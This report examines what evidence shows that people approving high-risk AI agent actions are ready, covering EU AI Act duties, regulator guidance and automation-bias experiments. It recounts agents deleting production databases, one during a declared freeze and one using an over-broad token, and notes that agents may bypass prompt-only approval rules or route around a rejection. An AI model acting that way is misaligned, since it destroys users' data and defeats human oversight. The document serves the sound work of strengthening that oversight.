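# Training and Readiness Evidence for People Who Approve High-Risk AI Agent Actions

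## What an approver does and what being ready would mean

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through software tools, such as running commands, sending payments or changing records, as well as producing text. A mistake in a conversation usually stays in the text, but *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the same mistake in live software can delete a file, leak a secret or make an unintended transfer. Developers therefore often make an agent stop and ask a person before it takes a risky step. Action approval is that person's decision, before the step runs, to allow one specific proposed action. The approver is whoever has the power to approve or reject that action.

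There appears to be no accepted qualification for approvers. It is an open question what a person should demonstrate before being allowed to approve high-risk actions, and how much the approval screen can vary between approvers before members of a team start deciding the same case differently.

### An example: deleting rows from a billing database

Suppose a company charged some customers twice on 3 March because its payment program resent charges that had already gone through. An engineer asks an AI agent to fix the problem. The agent reads the logs, lists 1,840 duplicate charges and corrects the program. It then asks permission to run a command on the production database, the live database that customers' accounts depend on. The command would delete the row for every 3 March charge that matches an earlier charge that day in customer, product and amount. The approver sees the command, a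 one-line reason ("remove duplicate charges") and buttons to approve or reject it.

To decide well, the approver has to establish what the action targets, how much it would affect, whether anyone could reverse it, whether it fits the request, and how good the evidence for it is.

An approver first has to identify which system an action will affect. Companies commonly keep a staging database, a copy for testing, alongside the production database. The tables often have the same names in both, so the text of a command may not show which database it will change. That depends on the connection and the agent's credentials, and the approver needs to know where to look them up. At the software company PocketOS, an agent working on a staging task hit a credentials problem and, Techzine reports, used an access token that was meant for a limited function but carried broad permissions. According to the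 OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), the company lost its whole production database and had a 30-hour outage. The agent acted on its own, so the case doesn't test an approver's judgment, but anyone who relied on the word "staging" in the task would have missed the danger.

The target can also change between steps. Alexey Grigorev, founder of the course platform DataTalks.Club, describes a case from February 2026 in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*. He was using an agent with Terraform, a tool that creates and destroys cloud infrastructure and lists what it manages in a "state file". His new laptop lacked the file, so Terraform began to build things that already existed, and he told the agent to remove the duplicates. Meanwhile, he gave it the archive from his old computer. The agent unpacked the archive, which replaced the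 state file with an older one describing the real course platform. It then proposed a destroy command as a cleaner way to finish. Grigorev had not noticed the unpacking, and the proposal looked logical to him, so he let it run. The command erased the platform's infrastructure and a database holding two and a half years of student work.

An approver checks scope mostly by counting the rows a command would affect. The billing command matches 1,912 rows, but the agent listed only 1,840 duplicates. The other 72 are legitimate charges to customers who bought the same thing twice that day. An approver who can read a database query will find the gap by counting the rows that match the command's condition, which changes no data. The approver should also know whether deleting a charge automatically deletes linked rows in other tables, such as refunds or tax records.

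Undoing the deletion depends on the backups. A backup from two in the morning would contain the missing rows, but restoring it over the live database would erase every payment made since then. Someone would have to restore it elsewhere and copy the rows across. The approver needs to know when the last backup ran and whether anyone has ever restored one. Grigorev had automatic snapshots but had not fully tested the restore path. The snapshots disappeared with the database, and he recovered his data a day later only because Amazon's support staff found a copy he could not see.

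The engineer asked for a repair, and deleting charges may go beyond that. Bookkeepers normally cancel a wrong charge with a credit entry and leave the original in place, so judging whether the deletion fits the request takes some knowledge of accounting as well as databases. The approver also needs to know about any standing instructions. Fortune (2025) reported that an agent from the coding platform Replit, which the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out, deleted a live database during a declared freeze on changes, wiping data on more than 1,200 executives. A reviewer who knew of the freeze could have rejected that command without understanding the code.

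The one-line reason on the screen adds little evidence because it comes from the agent whose action is in question. The payment provider's log of 3 March would be better, because the agent cannot write to it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a violation that an approver would miss by checking only the last step. A user allows an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Several steps later, the agent has copied raw invoice rows into a report and asks to send it to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name are all acceptable, and the approver can detect the violation only from the file's history.

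### What "high-risk" refers to

The billing deletion is a high-risk action, meaning one whose harm would be serious, hard to reverse or felt by others. Designers of approval systems use similar tests. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) sorts actions by reversibility and impact. Rules block some actions and allow others, and the rest go to a person. In the three-tier scheme of *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), routine steps run and are logged, medium-risk steps trigger a notice with a short window to cancel, and high-risk steps wait until the user approves, rejects or modifies them. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a deployed platform for scientific computing with more specific rules. Its agents may edit files in the user's own project folders without asking, but must ask before writing anywhere else in the home directory, because that could change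 the agents' own permissions.

These rules determine what an approver sees, and they can be wrong. An action's form is a poor guide to its risk. For example, Chen and colleagues note that a single click is high-risk if it confirms a destructive operation.

In EU law, the same phrase describes a system. Under *Article 6* of the AI Act, a system is high-risk if it is, or is a safety component of, a product that needs outside safety assessment under listed EU laws, or if it falls under a list of sensitive uses, subject to some exceptions. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give considerable weight to the provider's intended purpose for the system. An agent built only to repair billing software would therefore probably fall outside the category, even if its next command were dangerous. Because recruitment is a listed use,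 a program that ranks job applicants may be high-risk even if it never deletes or sends anything. The law firm Arthur Cox notes that, under the drafts, human involvement does not affect the classification, so adding an approver would not change it. The two meanings can overlap, because the draft guidelines also treat a general-purpose system as high-risk if its provider markets it for broad use without consistently excluding the listed uses.

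### What training can supply

Knowing the five checks does not guarantee that an approver can carry them out. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) treat oversight as mainly a way to reduce risk and identify four conditions for a person to do that effectively. The person must be able to make a real difference to the system or its effects (causal power), know enough about the situation and the available remedies (epistemic access), be able to choose a course and follow it through (self-control), and want to do the job properly (fitting intentions). They consider someone effective if and only if all four conditions hold to a degree that suits the context.

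In the same account, the first three together amount to moral responsibility. An approver who had five seconds and a one-line description may therefore not be morally responsible for a bad deletion, even though the log records their signature.

Sterz and colleagues think that training could in principle help with every condition. Its contribution is uneven, though, as the billing case makes plain.

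| Condition | What training can add | What has to come from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | Practice in rejecting, pausing and restoring | Authority to refuse, a rejection that actually stops the agent, time before the command runs |
| Epistemic access | Reading queries, understanding backups and billing rules, recognising typical agent mistakes | A screen that shows the target, the row count and the earlier steps, and time to check them |
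| Self-control | Noticing one's own inattention | A bearable workload and enough rest |
| Fitting intentions | A clear idea of what the role is for | Freedom from conflicting goals, such as a deadline for closing the billing ticket |

Causal power depends least on training. If the agent can respond to a refusal by deleting the same rows through another tool that doesn't require approval, the reject button is what Sterz and colleagues call a pseudo-option, and training can't fix it. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) similarly warns against treating an available takeover button as proof of effective control.

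Some experimental evidence suggests that the interface affects how well people judge agent requests. Hossain and colleagues tested 80 unpaid volunteers, with 20 people on each of four screens. On a conventional prompt with a short description, participants approved 66 of 120 unsafe requests. A different group approved 39 of 120 on a screen that added the exact details of the action, the user's original instructions and a full log of earlier steps. Nobody had more than two practice trials. The median decision took 16 seconds on the first screen and 39 on the second. The groups are small, but the gap is large enough to suggest that some apparent poor judgement is due to missing information. An approver's test score on one screen may therefore not carry over to another.

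Sterz and colleagues leave competence out of their definition because it makes a person more likely to meet the four conditions but is not itself one of them. They base their links between training and the conditions on reasoning and earlier research, and they say that some of these links still need considerable empirical work. Their framework is useful for finding what an approver lacks, but they decline to say how much effectiveness is enough in a given setting.

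### Errors, and how to count them

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output with less checking than it warrants. It produces two kinds of error. A commission error is following a wrong machine recommendation, for example by approving the deletion of all 1,912 rows. An omission error is failing to act because the machine raised no alarm. For example, the agent might class a smaller deletion as routine and run it without asking, and an approver who could have spotted it in the activity log might do nothing because no request appeared.

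The psychologist Linda Skitka tested how often people miss events when an automated aid stays silent and how often they follow its wrong directions. She reported the results to NASA in *Automation*. In a flight-simulation task with 80 students, half had an aid that announced events and recommended responses. Across 100 events, the aid stayed silent on six that needed a response and gave wrong directions on another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six silent events, compared with 0.18 for those without it. This difference directly measures how reliance on the aid affected vigilance. Students with the aid also followed 3.92 of the six wrong directions, although their other instruments showed the correct state. Yet they did better overall, with about 89 correct responses out of 100, compared with 84 for the other group. A good average can therefore hide poor performance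 in the cases for which an organisation wants a human check.

Complacency, a closely related term, means monitoring a machine too little when it usually works. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) found in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* that it arises when other tasks compete for the operator's attention. An approver might run the row count on all of the first 20 deletion requests, then on only four of the next 20 because nothing has gone wrong. That approver has probably become complacent, even if all 40 requests were harmless. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues link complacency to missing advice and automation bias to incorrect advice in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*.

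*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports that human-factors studies have found people who follow wrong recommendations even after looking at all the relevant information. Requiring an approver to open the log before approving may therefore be of limited help.

Two rates describe most of what matters in action approval. The catch rate is the share of harmful proposed actions that an approver rejects, and the false-rejection rate is the share of acceptable ones that the approver rejects. On the conventional prompt, participants in the study by Hossain and colleagues rejected 54 of 120 harmful requests (a catch rate of 45%) and 10 of 120 acceptable ones (a false-rejection rate of about 8%). Neither rate is much use alone, since a person who rejects everything has a perfect catch rate. Overall accuracy can also mislead. If one request in a hundred is harmful, a person who approves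 everything is right 99% of the time but catches no harmful requests.

### Four meanings of readiness

An organisation that calls its approvers ready may mean that they attended a course, know certain things, showed a skill in a test, or perform well on the job. For high-risk actions, readiness evidence means records or test results showing that an approver can tell acceptable from unacceptable actions under working conditions. Attendance is the easiest of the four to document, but it is the weakest evidence of that ability. Someone with a certificate for attending a database safety session might still miss the 72 extra rows.

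A written test of knowledge is better evidence of readiness, but people don't always act on what they know. In Skitka's experiment, every student with the aid correctly recalled that the other instruments were accurate, and 37 of the 40 recalled that the aid could fail. On average they thought the aid less reliable than it was, yet they followed most of its wrong directions. Grigorev, according to Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, knows Terraform well enough to cover it in his courses. This is a single case, and it happened late in the evening, but a Terraform exam probably wouldn't have predicted it.

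In a test of skill, the person does the work. The approver might receive the billing request among sound ones in a simulation and have to notice the mismatch in the row count. This is a seeded test, in which a harmless, known-bad request is placed among real or simulated ones to see whether the approver catches it. The result is more informative than a quiz score, though test conditions can be easier than those at work. Half the requests in Hossain and colleagues' study were malicious, and sessions lasted about 20 minutes. An approver at work may go weeks without a harmful request, and such uneventful stretches breed complacency.

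Performance on the job is what the organisation cares about, and it is the hardest of the four to observe. Harmful requests are rare, and a wrong approval may stay hidden until a customer complains. A wrong rejection may never be discovered, because the engineer finds another way to fix the bill. Test requests seeded among live ones come closer to measuring job performance, provided that approvers cannot recognise them and the system blocks the harmful command even if someone approves it.

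## What laws, regulators and companies require of approvers

The EU's AI Act contains detailed rules about the people who oversee AI systems, but it sets no test for them to pass. Some official guidance goes further on what overseers should learn, and Spain's AI agency recommends a way to test them. None of these documents appears to set a minimum score a person must reach to approve an action.

### The AI Act's oversight rules

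The Act places duties on providers, which develop AI systems or put them on the market, and on deployers, which use them. Most of the oversight rules apply only to systems the Act classifies as high-risk, so a recruitment example fits better than the billing agent. Suppose an employer uses an agent that ranks job applicants and then asks a recruiter to approve a batch of 200 rejection emails.

Under *Article 14*, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Article 14(4) lists five things that the provider must enable the recruiter to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

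- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to notice anomalies, such as a run of low scores for applicants who took career breaks
- remain aware of the risk of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly, for example by knowing what a score of 62 measures
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or halt it safely with a stop button or something similar, even while the emails are going out

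The provider only has to make these abilities possible. Under Article 26, the employer is mainly responsible for making sure a particular recruiter is fit for the job. Article 26(2) requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority" and to give them the necessary support. The Act does not define how much is necessary or set a syllabus, exam or number of training hours. Article 26(3) also leaves deployers free to organise their own resources when they carry out the provider's oversight measures. An employer could presumably choose a short course, a supervised trial period or a practical test, as long as it could defend the choice.

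Article 26(2) also requires authority, which training cannot supply. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for EU institutions, describes a Polish example in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment offices used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories that determined how much help they received. Advisers were formally allowed to override the result, but they had heavy workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to do so, and some local managers discouraged or banned overrides. An adviser under such a ban would lack this authority, however good their judgement.

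The EU AI Act has a more specific rule for remote biometric identification, such as finding a person in a crowd by comparing faces with a database. Under Article 14(5), a deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate.

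A second approver helps most when the two people make different mistakes. Participants in Hossain and colleagues' study missed 55% of harmful requests with the conventional prompt. If two such approvers both had to agree, and their misses were unrelated, about 30% of harmful requests would still get through. The pair would also block about 15% of acceptable requests, compared with 8% for one person. The benefit shrinks if the second approver tends to defer to the first. The EDPS therefore distinguishes a sequential check, in which the second person reviews the first person's decision, from a parallel one, in which neither knows the other's decision. Article 14(5) requires separate verification but does not expressly bar the second person from seeing the first decision.

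### The 2026 amendment and the new dates

Article 4 of the Act covers many more people because it applies to AI systems at every level of risk. It originally required providers and deployers to do their best to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy, meaning the knowledge and skills to use AI in an informed way. In July 2026, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), replaced that duty with a weaker one. Providers and deployers must now take measures "to support the development of AI literacy" among staff and others who operate AI on their behalf. They must consider those people's knowledge and experience, the setting, and whoever the system will affect, but they do not have to guarantee "any specific level of AI literacy of any individual".

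The lawmakers explain in the preamble that a strict duty would not suit every kind of organisation and added to the burden on smaller firms. The law firm A&O Shearman, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), calls the new version an obligation of means, under which a company must make an effort but need not achieve a particular result.

Article 4 is probably the only one of these three articles that matters for the engineer who approves the billing agent's deletion. The company could probably comply by offering suitable training, even if the engineer learned little from it. The duty may become more specific, because the Commission must publish practical examples of compliance and the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which brings together the member states, must recommend common objectives.

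The amendment loosened Article 4 but left Article 26, which covers high-risk systems, unchanged. The sentence about individuals limits only the literacy duty in Article 4. A recruiter who oversees a high-risk system will still need to be competent personally, however competent their colleagues are on average.

That requirement does not apply yet. The Parliament and Council postponed Articles 14 and 26 from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed sensitive uses, such as recruitment, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. One reason given in the preamble is the late arrival of technical standards, which are meant to set out in detail how providers can comply.

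The rules will apply to a system placed on the market before their start date for that system only if its design changes significantly after that date. An employer that keeps an unchanged ranking system from 2026 might therefore never have to ensure that its recruiters are competent under Article 26(2). The exception is systems meant for public authorities, whose providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030. The amendment also requires the Commission to write guidelines on applying Article 26, which could clarify what "necessary competence" involves.

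### What regulators think overseers should learn

The EDPS describes a suitable operator more fully. It says operators should have fitting intentions, as Sterz and colleagues use the term, and expertise in the field where the system works. For example, someone who checks a system that finds disease in MRI scans may need to know radiology. The EDPS stresses that it is not interpreting the law, and it covers automated decisions in general, including those made by simple fixed rules.

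The EDPS also says that training should at least teach operators how the system works, where it tends to fail, what procedures to follow and which tools let them step in. For the billing agent, operators might study past commands that matched too many rows, then practise rejecting one and restoring deleted records. The EDPS cites research suggesting that direct exposure to failures during training can reduce automation bias. The next section covers experiments that test this claim.

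Operators should also know what the human check is for and which mistakes matter most. The EDPS notes that wrongly flagging a legitimate bank transaction as fraud annoys a customer, while failing to detect breast cancer can be fatal. Operators also need criteria for judging cases with no clear right answer. Trainers should adapt the training to people's experience and prior knowledge, so giving every approver the same course would not follow the EDPS's advice.

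For tasks that are not urgent, the EDPS suggests asking operators to make their own decision before they see the system's. An approver can't do quite the same with an agent's request, because the request is the agent's proposal. But before opening the command, they could use the payment provider's log to write down how many duplicate charges they expect, so that a large difference would stand out.

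To counter complacency after training, the EDPS recommends "awareness checkpoints", which are short scenario questions or simulated anomalies that appear during work. These refresh the operator's attention and produce data on readiness over time. The EDPS also recommends regular external audits that cover the people as well as the software, including whether operators have enough time and whether their training encourages them to question the system.

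Spain's AI supervision agency comes closest to describing a test. In a non-binding guide to human oversight, AESIA (2025) recommends an evaluation alongside training to make sure that people have absorbed it. It also recommends that the provider build in a "forced error" mode, in which the system deliberately produces some wrong outputs on cases like those in real use. The deployer then studies how people respond, both before the system goes live and as part of their training.

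One of AESIA's examples is an insulin pump that proposes doses for a doctor to approve. In forced error mode, it suggests an unsuitable dose based on abnormal blood values. The doctor has to notice the problem, mark the dose as wrong and enter the correct one. This is a seeded test that also checks whether the approver knows the right answer, which a rejection alone would not show. In a similar exercise for the billing agent, the engineer would have to correct the command so that it matched only the 1,840 duplicates.

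AESIA would allow the mode only in test environments, because a false output in live use could cause a real error. The EDPS, however, wants some simulated anomalies in the normal workflow. If the system reliably blocked planted requests from being executed, the two positions would be compatible. AESIA does not say how many errors to plant or how many a person must catch.

AESIA also advises paying special attention to training and evaluation when a new version of the data or model arrives. An approver who has learned the typical mistakes of one version of an agent may be unprepared for those of its replacement. A test result from before the change could therefore be weak evidence of readiness, even if the approver's skills have not changed.

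In its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) calls on organisations to define, assess and document their processes for operator proficiency, along with relevant technical standards and certifications. NIST leaves the required level of proficiency to each organisation. Read strictly, the framework calls for an assessment of the processes, so a company could follow it without reporting how each operator performed.

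### Finance, Singapore and one company's sign-off rule

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) does not intend to introduce AI-specific rules and expects the firms it regulates to manage AI under existing frameworks, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026). In May 2026 the FCA invited feedback on what good AI practice looks like, and by June it was developing guidance with examples of good and poor practice. Ropes & Gray advises firms to be able to show evidence of how their AI governance works. If a bank's staff approve payments that an AI agent proposes, the staff's test results would be useful evidence of this kind, even if no rule requires them.

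Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) has written guidance specifically for agents, the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. The country's digital ministry announced it in January 2026 in *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. IMDA warns that making people continuously approve an agent's actions can cause automation bias and alert fatigue. It recommends limits on what agents can do, and Computer Weekly reports that it also wants organisations to define checkpoints that require human approval.

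Singapore's framework for agentic AI uses mild language on training. According to *Singapore launches new Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, by the law firm Rahmat Lim & Partners, users should at least know what actions the agent can take, what data it can access and what their own responsibilities are. Organisations also "should consider" training employees to oversee agents effectively.

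IMDA is firmer about technical controls. In a case study of OpenClaw, an open-source agent that works through chat apps, it advises organisations to enforce human approval through system controls where possible. An agent may bypass or "forget" an instruction that exists only in its prompt. Before deployment, the organisation should try actions that the agent is not allowed to take and confirm that the restrictions work. Testing whether the agent stops and asks does not show whether the approver can recognise a bad request.

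Few companies appear to publish rules on who may approve an agent's actions. IMDA describes one that does, the automation company Dayos, which replaced its own IT ticketing system with an agent. Dayos scored every type of ticket on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. It then sorted the tickets into three tiers.

The lowest tier contains about 60% of tickets, such as password resets. The agent proposes an action and the user who asked for help confirms it, without an engineer. A designated reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. The middle tier, about 30%, includes changes to the company's accounting categories and repairs to failed connections between programs. For these tickets, the agent diagnoses the problem and proposes a fix, but a "qualified engineer" must review and approve it before anything runs. The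 agent does not work on the remaining 10%, which covers production deployments and changes to security or permissions.

Dayos therefore uses expert approval for actions of moderate risk and keeps the agent away from the most dangerous ones. The billing deletion would arguably belong in the top tier, in which case nobody would need to be ready to approve it. Keeping the agent away from such tasks is a cautious response to the lack of a recognised qualification, but it gives up any time the agent would save on them. IMDA does not explain in its description what makes an engineer qualified. The qualifications needed may also differ between tickets in the same tier, since an engineer who can repair a connection may know little about accounting categories.

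The table compares the documents. The FCA entry describes its position as of June 2026.

| Document | Who it covers | What it asks for | Test or pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 4 | Staff and others who operate AI for a provider or deployer | Measures to support AI literacy | None; no set level for any individual |
| AI Act, Article 14(4) | Overseers of high-risk systems | A system that enables five abilities | None |
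| AI Act, Article 14(5) | People who verify remote biometric matches | Separate confirmation by at least two competent, trained and authorised people | None |
| AI Act, Article 26(2) | Overseers whom deployers of high-risk systems appoint | Necessary competence, training, authority and support | None |
| EDPS advice | Operators who oversee automated decisions | Fitting intentions, expertise and training that includes system failures | Suggests simulated anomalies; no pass mark |
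| AESIA guide | Overseers of high-risk systems | Training with an evaluation | Suggests forced errors; no pass mark |
| NIST framework | Operators and practitioners in organisations that adopt it | Defined, assessed and documented proficiency processes | Left to the organisation |
| FCA approach | Regulated financial firms | AI management under existing frameworks | No AI-specific rules planned |
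| IMDA guidance | Organisations that deploy agents | Approval checkpoints and consideration of training | Suggests testing the approval controls |
| Dayos rule | Engineers who approve medium-risk IT actions | Review and sign-off by a qualified engineer | None described |

### Can the law require awareness of automation bias?

Of the five abilities in Article 14(4), awareness of automation bias may be the hardest to verify. An inspector can check for an on-screen warning or a training record, but neither shows whether a recruiter is still alert to the bias by the fortieth batch of emails. Questioning the recruiter may not help much, since Skitka's experiment showed that people can know an aid is fallible and still follow it.

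An approval rate also doesn't show by itself whether an approver is reviewing carefully. The EDPS cites an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, which found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. The officers may have deferred to the system too readily, or the system may usually have been right. Suppose two approvers review the same 1,000 requests from an agent, 50 of which are harmful, and each approves 95% of them. An excellent approver rejects exactly the 50 harmful requests, while a careless one who rejects 50 at random catches only two or three of them.

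A second objection is that the duty could make people reject too much. Article 14(4) names over-reliance but does not mention the opposite mistake, unwarranted distrust. An approver who has heard only about over-reliance, and who expects blame for a harmful approval, can easily avoid that blame by rejecting requests. Suppose that, for the same 1,000 requests, a warning raised an approver's catch rate from 45% to 60% and their false-rejection rate from 8% to 20%. The approver would stop seven or eight more harmful actions and block 114 more acceptable ones. That could be worthwhile for deletions from a production database, but probably not for meeting invitations. Frequent rejections could also encourage engineers to bypass the approval step.

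Still, the duty is reasonable because many organisations push staff towards acceptance, and a one-sided warning may partly offset that pressure. The EDPS cites Robodebt, an Australian scheme that matched tax and welfare records to recover supposed overpayments. Staff were formally responsible for checking the debt notices, but performance targets rewarded volume, and many employees processed notices without a proper review. Too many rejections would not be the main danger in such a workplace.

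The other abilities on the list also provide some balance, because a recruiter who understands the system's limits and interprets its scores correctly has grounds to accept a sound recommendation as well as to refuse a poor one. The EDPS's advice to tell operators which errors matter most would help for the same reason.

Regulators cannot observe an overseer's state of mind, but verification is less of a problem if they look at what providers and deployers do. Article 14(3) allows a provider to specify oversight measures for the deployer to carry out, and Article 26(1) requires the deployer to take steps to follow the instructions for use. A provider could therefore write forced error tests into those instructions, and an inspector could ask the deployer for the results. The Act does not require this method, so the strength of the duty will depend heavily on forthcoming standards and guidelines.

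AESIA's examples describe only people who must spot a wrong output. A deployer that tested approvers only on such cases could measure their catch rate but not their false-rejection rate, so the test would also need to include sound requests.

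## Experiments on training people to catch machine errors

The advice to expose operators to failures during training has some experimental support, much of it from the Berlin Institute of Technology. The psychologist Dietrich Manzey and his colleagues there had engineering students look after a simulated spacecraft with an automated aid that sometimes went wrong. They varied what the students experienced before the aid failed, so their results bear directly on training. Most other studies either gave everyone the same training or compared groups that differed in many other ways, so they are weaker evidence on this question.

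### Hearing about failures and experiencing them

For *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey recruited 24 students and later excluded one for not following the instructions. The students supervised a program that ran a spacecraft's life support, including its oxygen, pressure and temperature. Occasionally something broke, such as a valve, and an automated aid raised an alarm, named the fault and listed the steps for dealing with it, which the student carried out. Students could check the aid by clicking on tank levels, flow rates and graphs of recent readings, but each reading disappeared after ten seconds. They also had two small side tasks to do at the same time.

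All the students practised finding and repairing faults by hand before they used the aid. The researchers then told everyone that the aid could fail and warned them to cross-check it. For about half the students, the aid worked correctly on all ten practice faults. For the others, it did not report two of the ten. The researchers had these students record every fault and gave them feedback on what they had detected, to make sure they noticed the aid's failures.

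The test lasted 100 minutes and contained 14 faults. The aid handled the first nine correctly and missed the tenth. Of the students who had only heard about failures, 80% did not respond to the tenth fault before it became extremely critical, compared with 18% of those who had experienced missed alarms in practice. The experienced students had also looked at more readings during quiet periods, about 19 a minute compared with 14. When the aid later missed another fault, the two groups did about equally well, with 22% and 18% failing to respond. The first group had apparently learned from one real miss what they had not learned from the warning. Approvers can learn this safely in a simulator, whereas those who learn it at work may lose a database.

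The fourteenth fault tested for commission errors. The aid raised the alarm but named the wrong fault, and 74% of the students ordered the wrong repair, with hardly any difference between the groups. By then, both groups had experienced two missed alarms during the test, which makes the comparison less clear, and a study of 23 people could easily fail to detect a moderate difference. During the first nine faults, before those missed alarms, both groups checked only about 60% of the readings relevant to the aid's diagnoses. Students who had seen the aid miss faults in training watched for missed faults, but they accepted its diagnoses as readily as the other students did.

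This matters for action approval because approving a harmful request is a commission error. The agent has already drawn the approver's attention by asking permission, and the danger is that the approver accepts what it proposes. These results suggest that training approvers on cases in which agents deleted data without asking would make them better at watching the activity log. It might not make them better at noticing that a deletion request covers 1,912 rows when it should cover 1,840.

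### Practice with wrong recommendations

Experiencing wrong recommendations seems to reduce commission errors. Bahner and colleagues describe an experiment from 2006 in which the aid gave some false diagnoses during training. Later, students who had experienced them checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly than students who had only been warned. But they did not look at more readings when no alarm was showing, so the benefit was again specific to the kind of failure they had seen.

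In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) tested whether such an experience also prevents errors. Their 88 students used an aid that worked more like an AI agent. It proposed a diagnosis and a plan, then carried out every step itself if the student confirmed them. According to *Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey), an earlier report of the same experiment, students had to pass a 45-minute test of their manual skills to take part. The researchers warned all of them to check each diagnosis before confirming it.

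The aid's first diagnosis of the session was wrong for half the students. Everyone then worked through either 5 or 20 faults that the aid diagnosed correctly, followed by one that it got wrong. The table shows how many students followed this last diagnosis.

| Earlier experience | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No false diagnosis | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 | 9 of 44 (20%) |
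| One false diagnosis | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 | 2 of 44 (5%) |

A single bad experience therefore cut the error rate by about three-quarters. The estimate is based on only eleven errors, so the true effect could be much smaller or larger. But the researchers randomly assigned students to the groups, and chance alone would produce a gap this large less than 3% of the time.

The early failure affected the students' checking for longer than it affected their trust in the aid. Among those who worked through 20 correct diagnoses, trust fell sharply after the failure and then slowly recovered. Yet these students kept checking 97% of the readings they needed throughout the two-hour session, compared with 92% for students who had seen no failure. Asking people how much they trust an agent may therefore be a poor way to tell whether they are still checking it.

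The effect is probably weaker at work, for two reasons. Manzey and colleagues point out that over-reliance normally develops over months or years, but a laboratory has to compress that into hours. The simulator also gave quick feedback, because the alarm stayed red after a wrong repair. An approver who lets a bad deletion through may not find out for weeks, and so may not learn from the mistake.

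The researchers also looked into why eleven students had followed the false diagnosis. They stopped the simulation immediately after the decision and asked the students what they had checked. Six had not opened every necessary reading. The other five had opened them all, but four of them could not correctly report what they had seen. Three said that the nitrogen flow had been normal, although the reading they had opened was much lower. Only one student followed the aid knowing that the evidence contradicted it.

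Manzey and colleagues call this "looking-but-not-seeing". In another experiment in the same paper, 11 of the 18 students who followed a wrong recommendation had opened every reading they needed. Students who caught the error spent noticeably longer on readings that did not fit the diagnosis. An approval system can record that an engineer ran the row count before allowing the billing deletion, but these results suggest the record would not show that the engineer noticed the number.

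### Can training prevent automation bias?

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, the 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, concluded that automation bias occurs in both novices and experts and "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". Manzey also led or co-wrote the Berlin experiments, which raises the question of how their results fit with this conclusion.

The experiments agree that neither warnings nor ordinary practice is enough. Every student in the 2008 and 2012 experiments received a warning that the aid could fail, but many still made errors by following it. In the 2012 experiment, students who had worked through 20 correct diagnoses did not do significantly better than those who had worked through 5.

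The claim about training is true only if "prevented" means eliminated. Two of the 44 students who had already experienced a false diagnosis still followed another one. But most organisations would welcome a fall from 20% to 5%, and Manzey and colleagues themselves suggest that training programmes could use such experiences. Training with the right kind of failure probably reduces commission errors without eliminating them. If one trained approver in twenty would let a harmful deletion through, a company would still need backups and limits on what the agent can delete.

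### Doctors with AI training

Organisations may well prefer a general course on AI to a simulator, especially because the AI Act's literacy duty requires only measures to support learning. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course of this kind. The course covered what large language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically.

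Between June and August 2025, the doctors each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers randomly assigned 22 doctors to receive the unmodified recommendations and the other 22 to receive recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of each group consulted the recommendations. Three doctors who did not know which group a participant was in scored the quality of the diagnostic reasoning.

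The doctors who received error-free recommendations scored 84.9% on average, and those who received flawed ones scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). This difference is averaged over all six cases, but the flawed recommendations contained errors in only three. If scores on the other three were unaffected, the loss on the cases with errors was about 28 points.

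The trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether the course worked. Without the course, the doctors might have lost 30 points, which would mean it helped a great deal, or the same 14 points, which would mean it did nothing. The trial does show that doctors remained vulnerable to wrong advice after 20 hours of training. To measure the course's effect, researchers would have to randomly assign doctors to take it or go without, then give both groups the same flawed recommendations.

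Zwaan and colleagues raised a different objection, that the result reflects the effect of wrong information in general. The same errors might have misled doctors just as much in a colleague's notes. The trial had no group that received the errors from a human source, so it cannot rule this out. A wrong diagnosis harms the patient either way, but the cause affects what to teach. If plausible advice from any source sways people, lessons on how language models work may help less than practice in checking claims against evidence.

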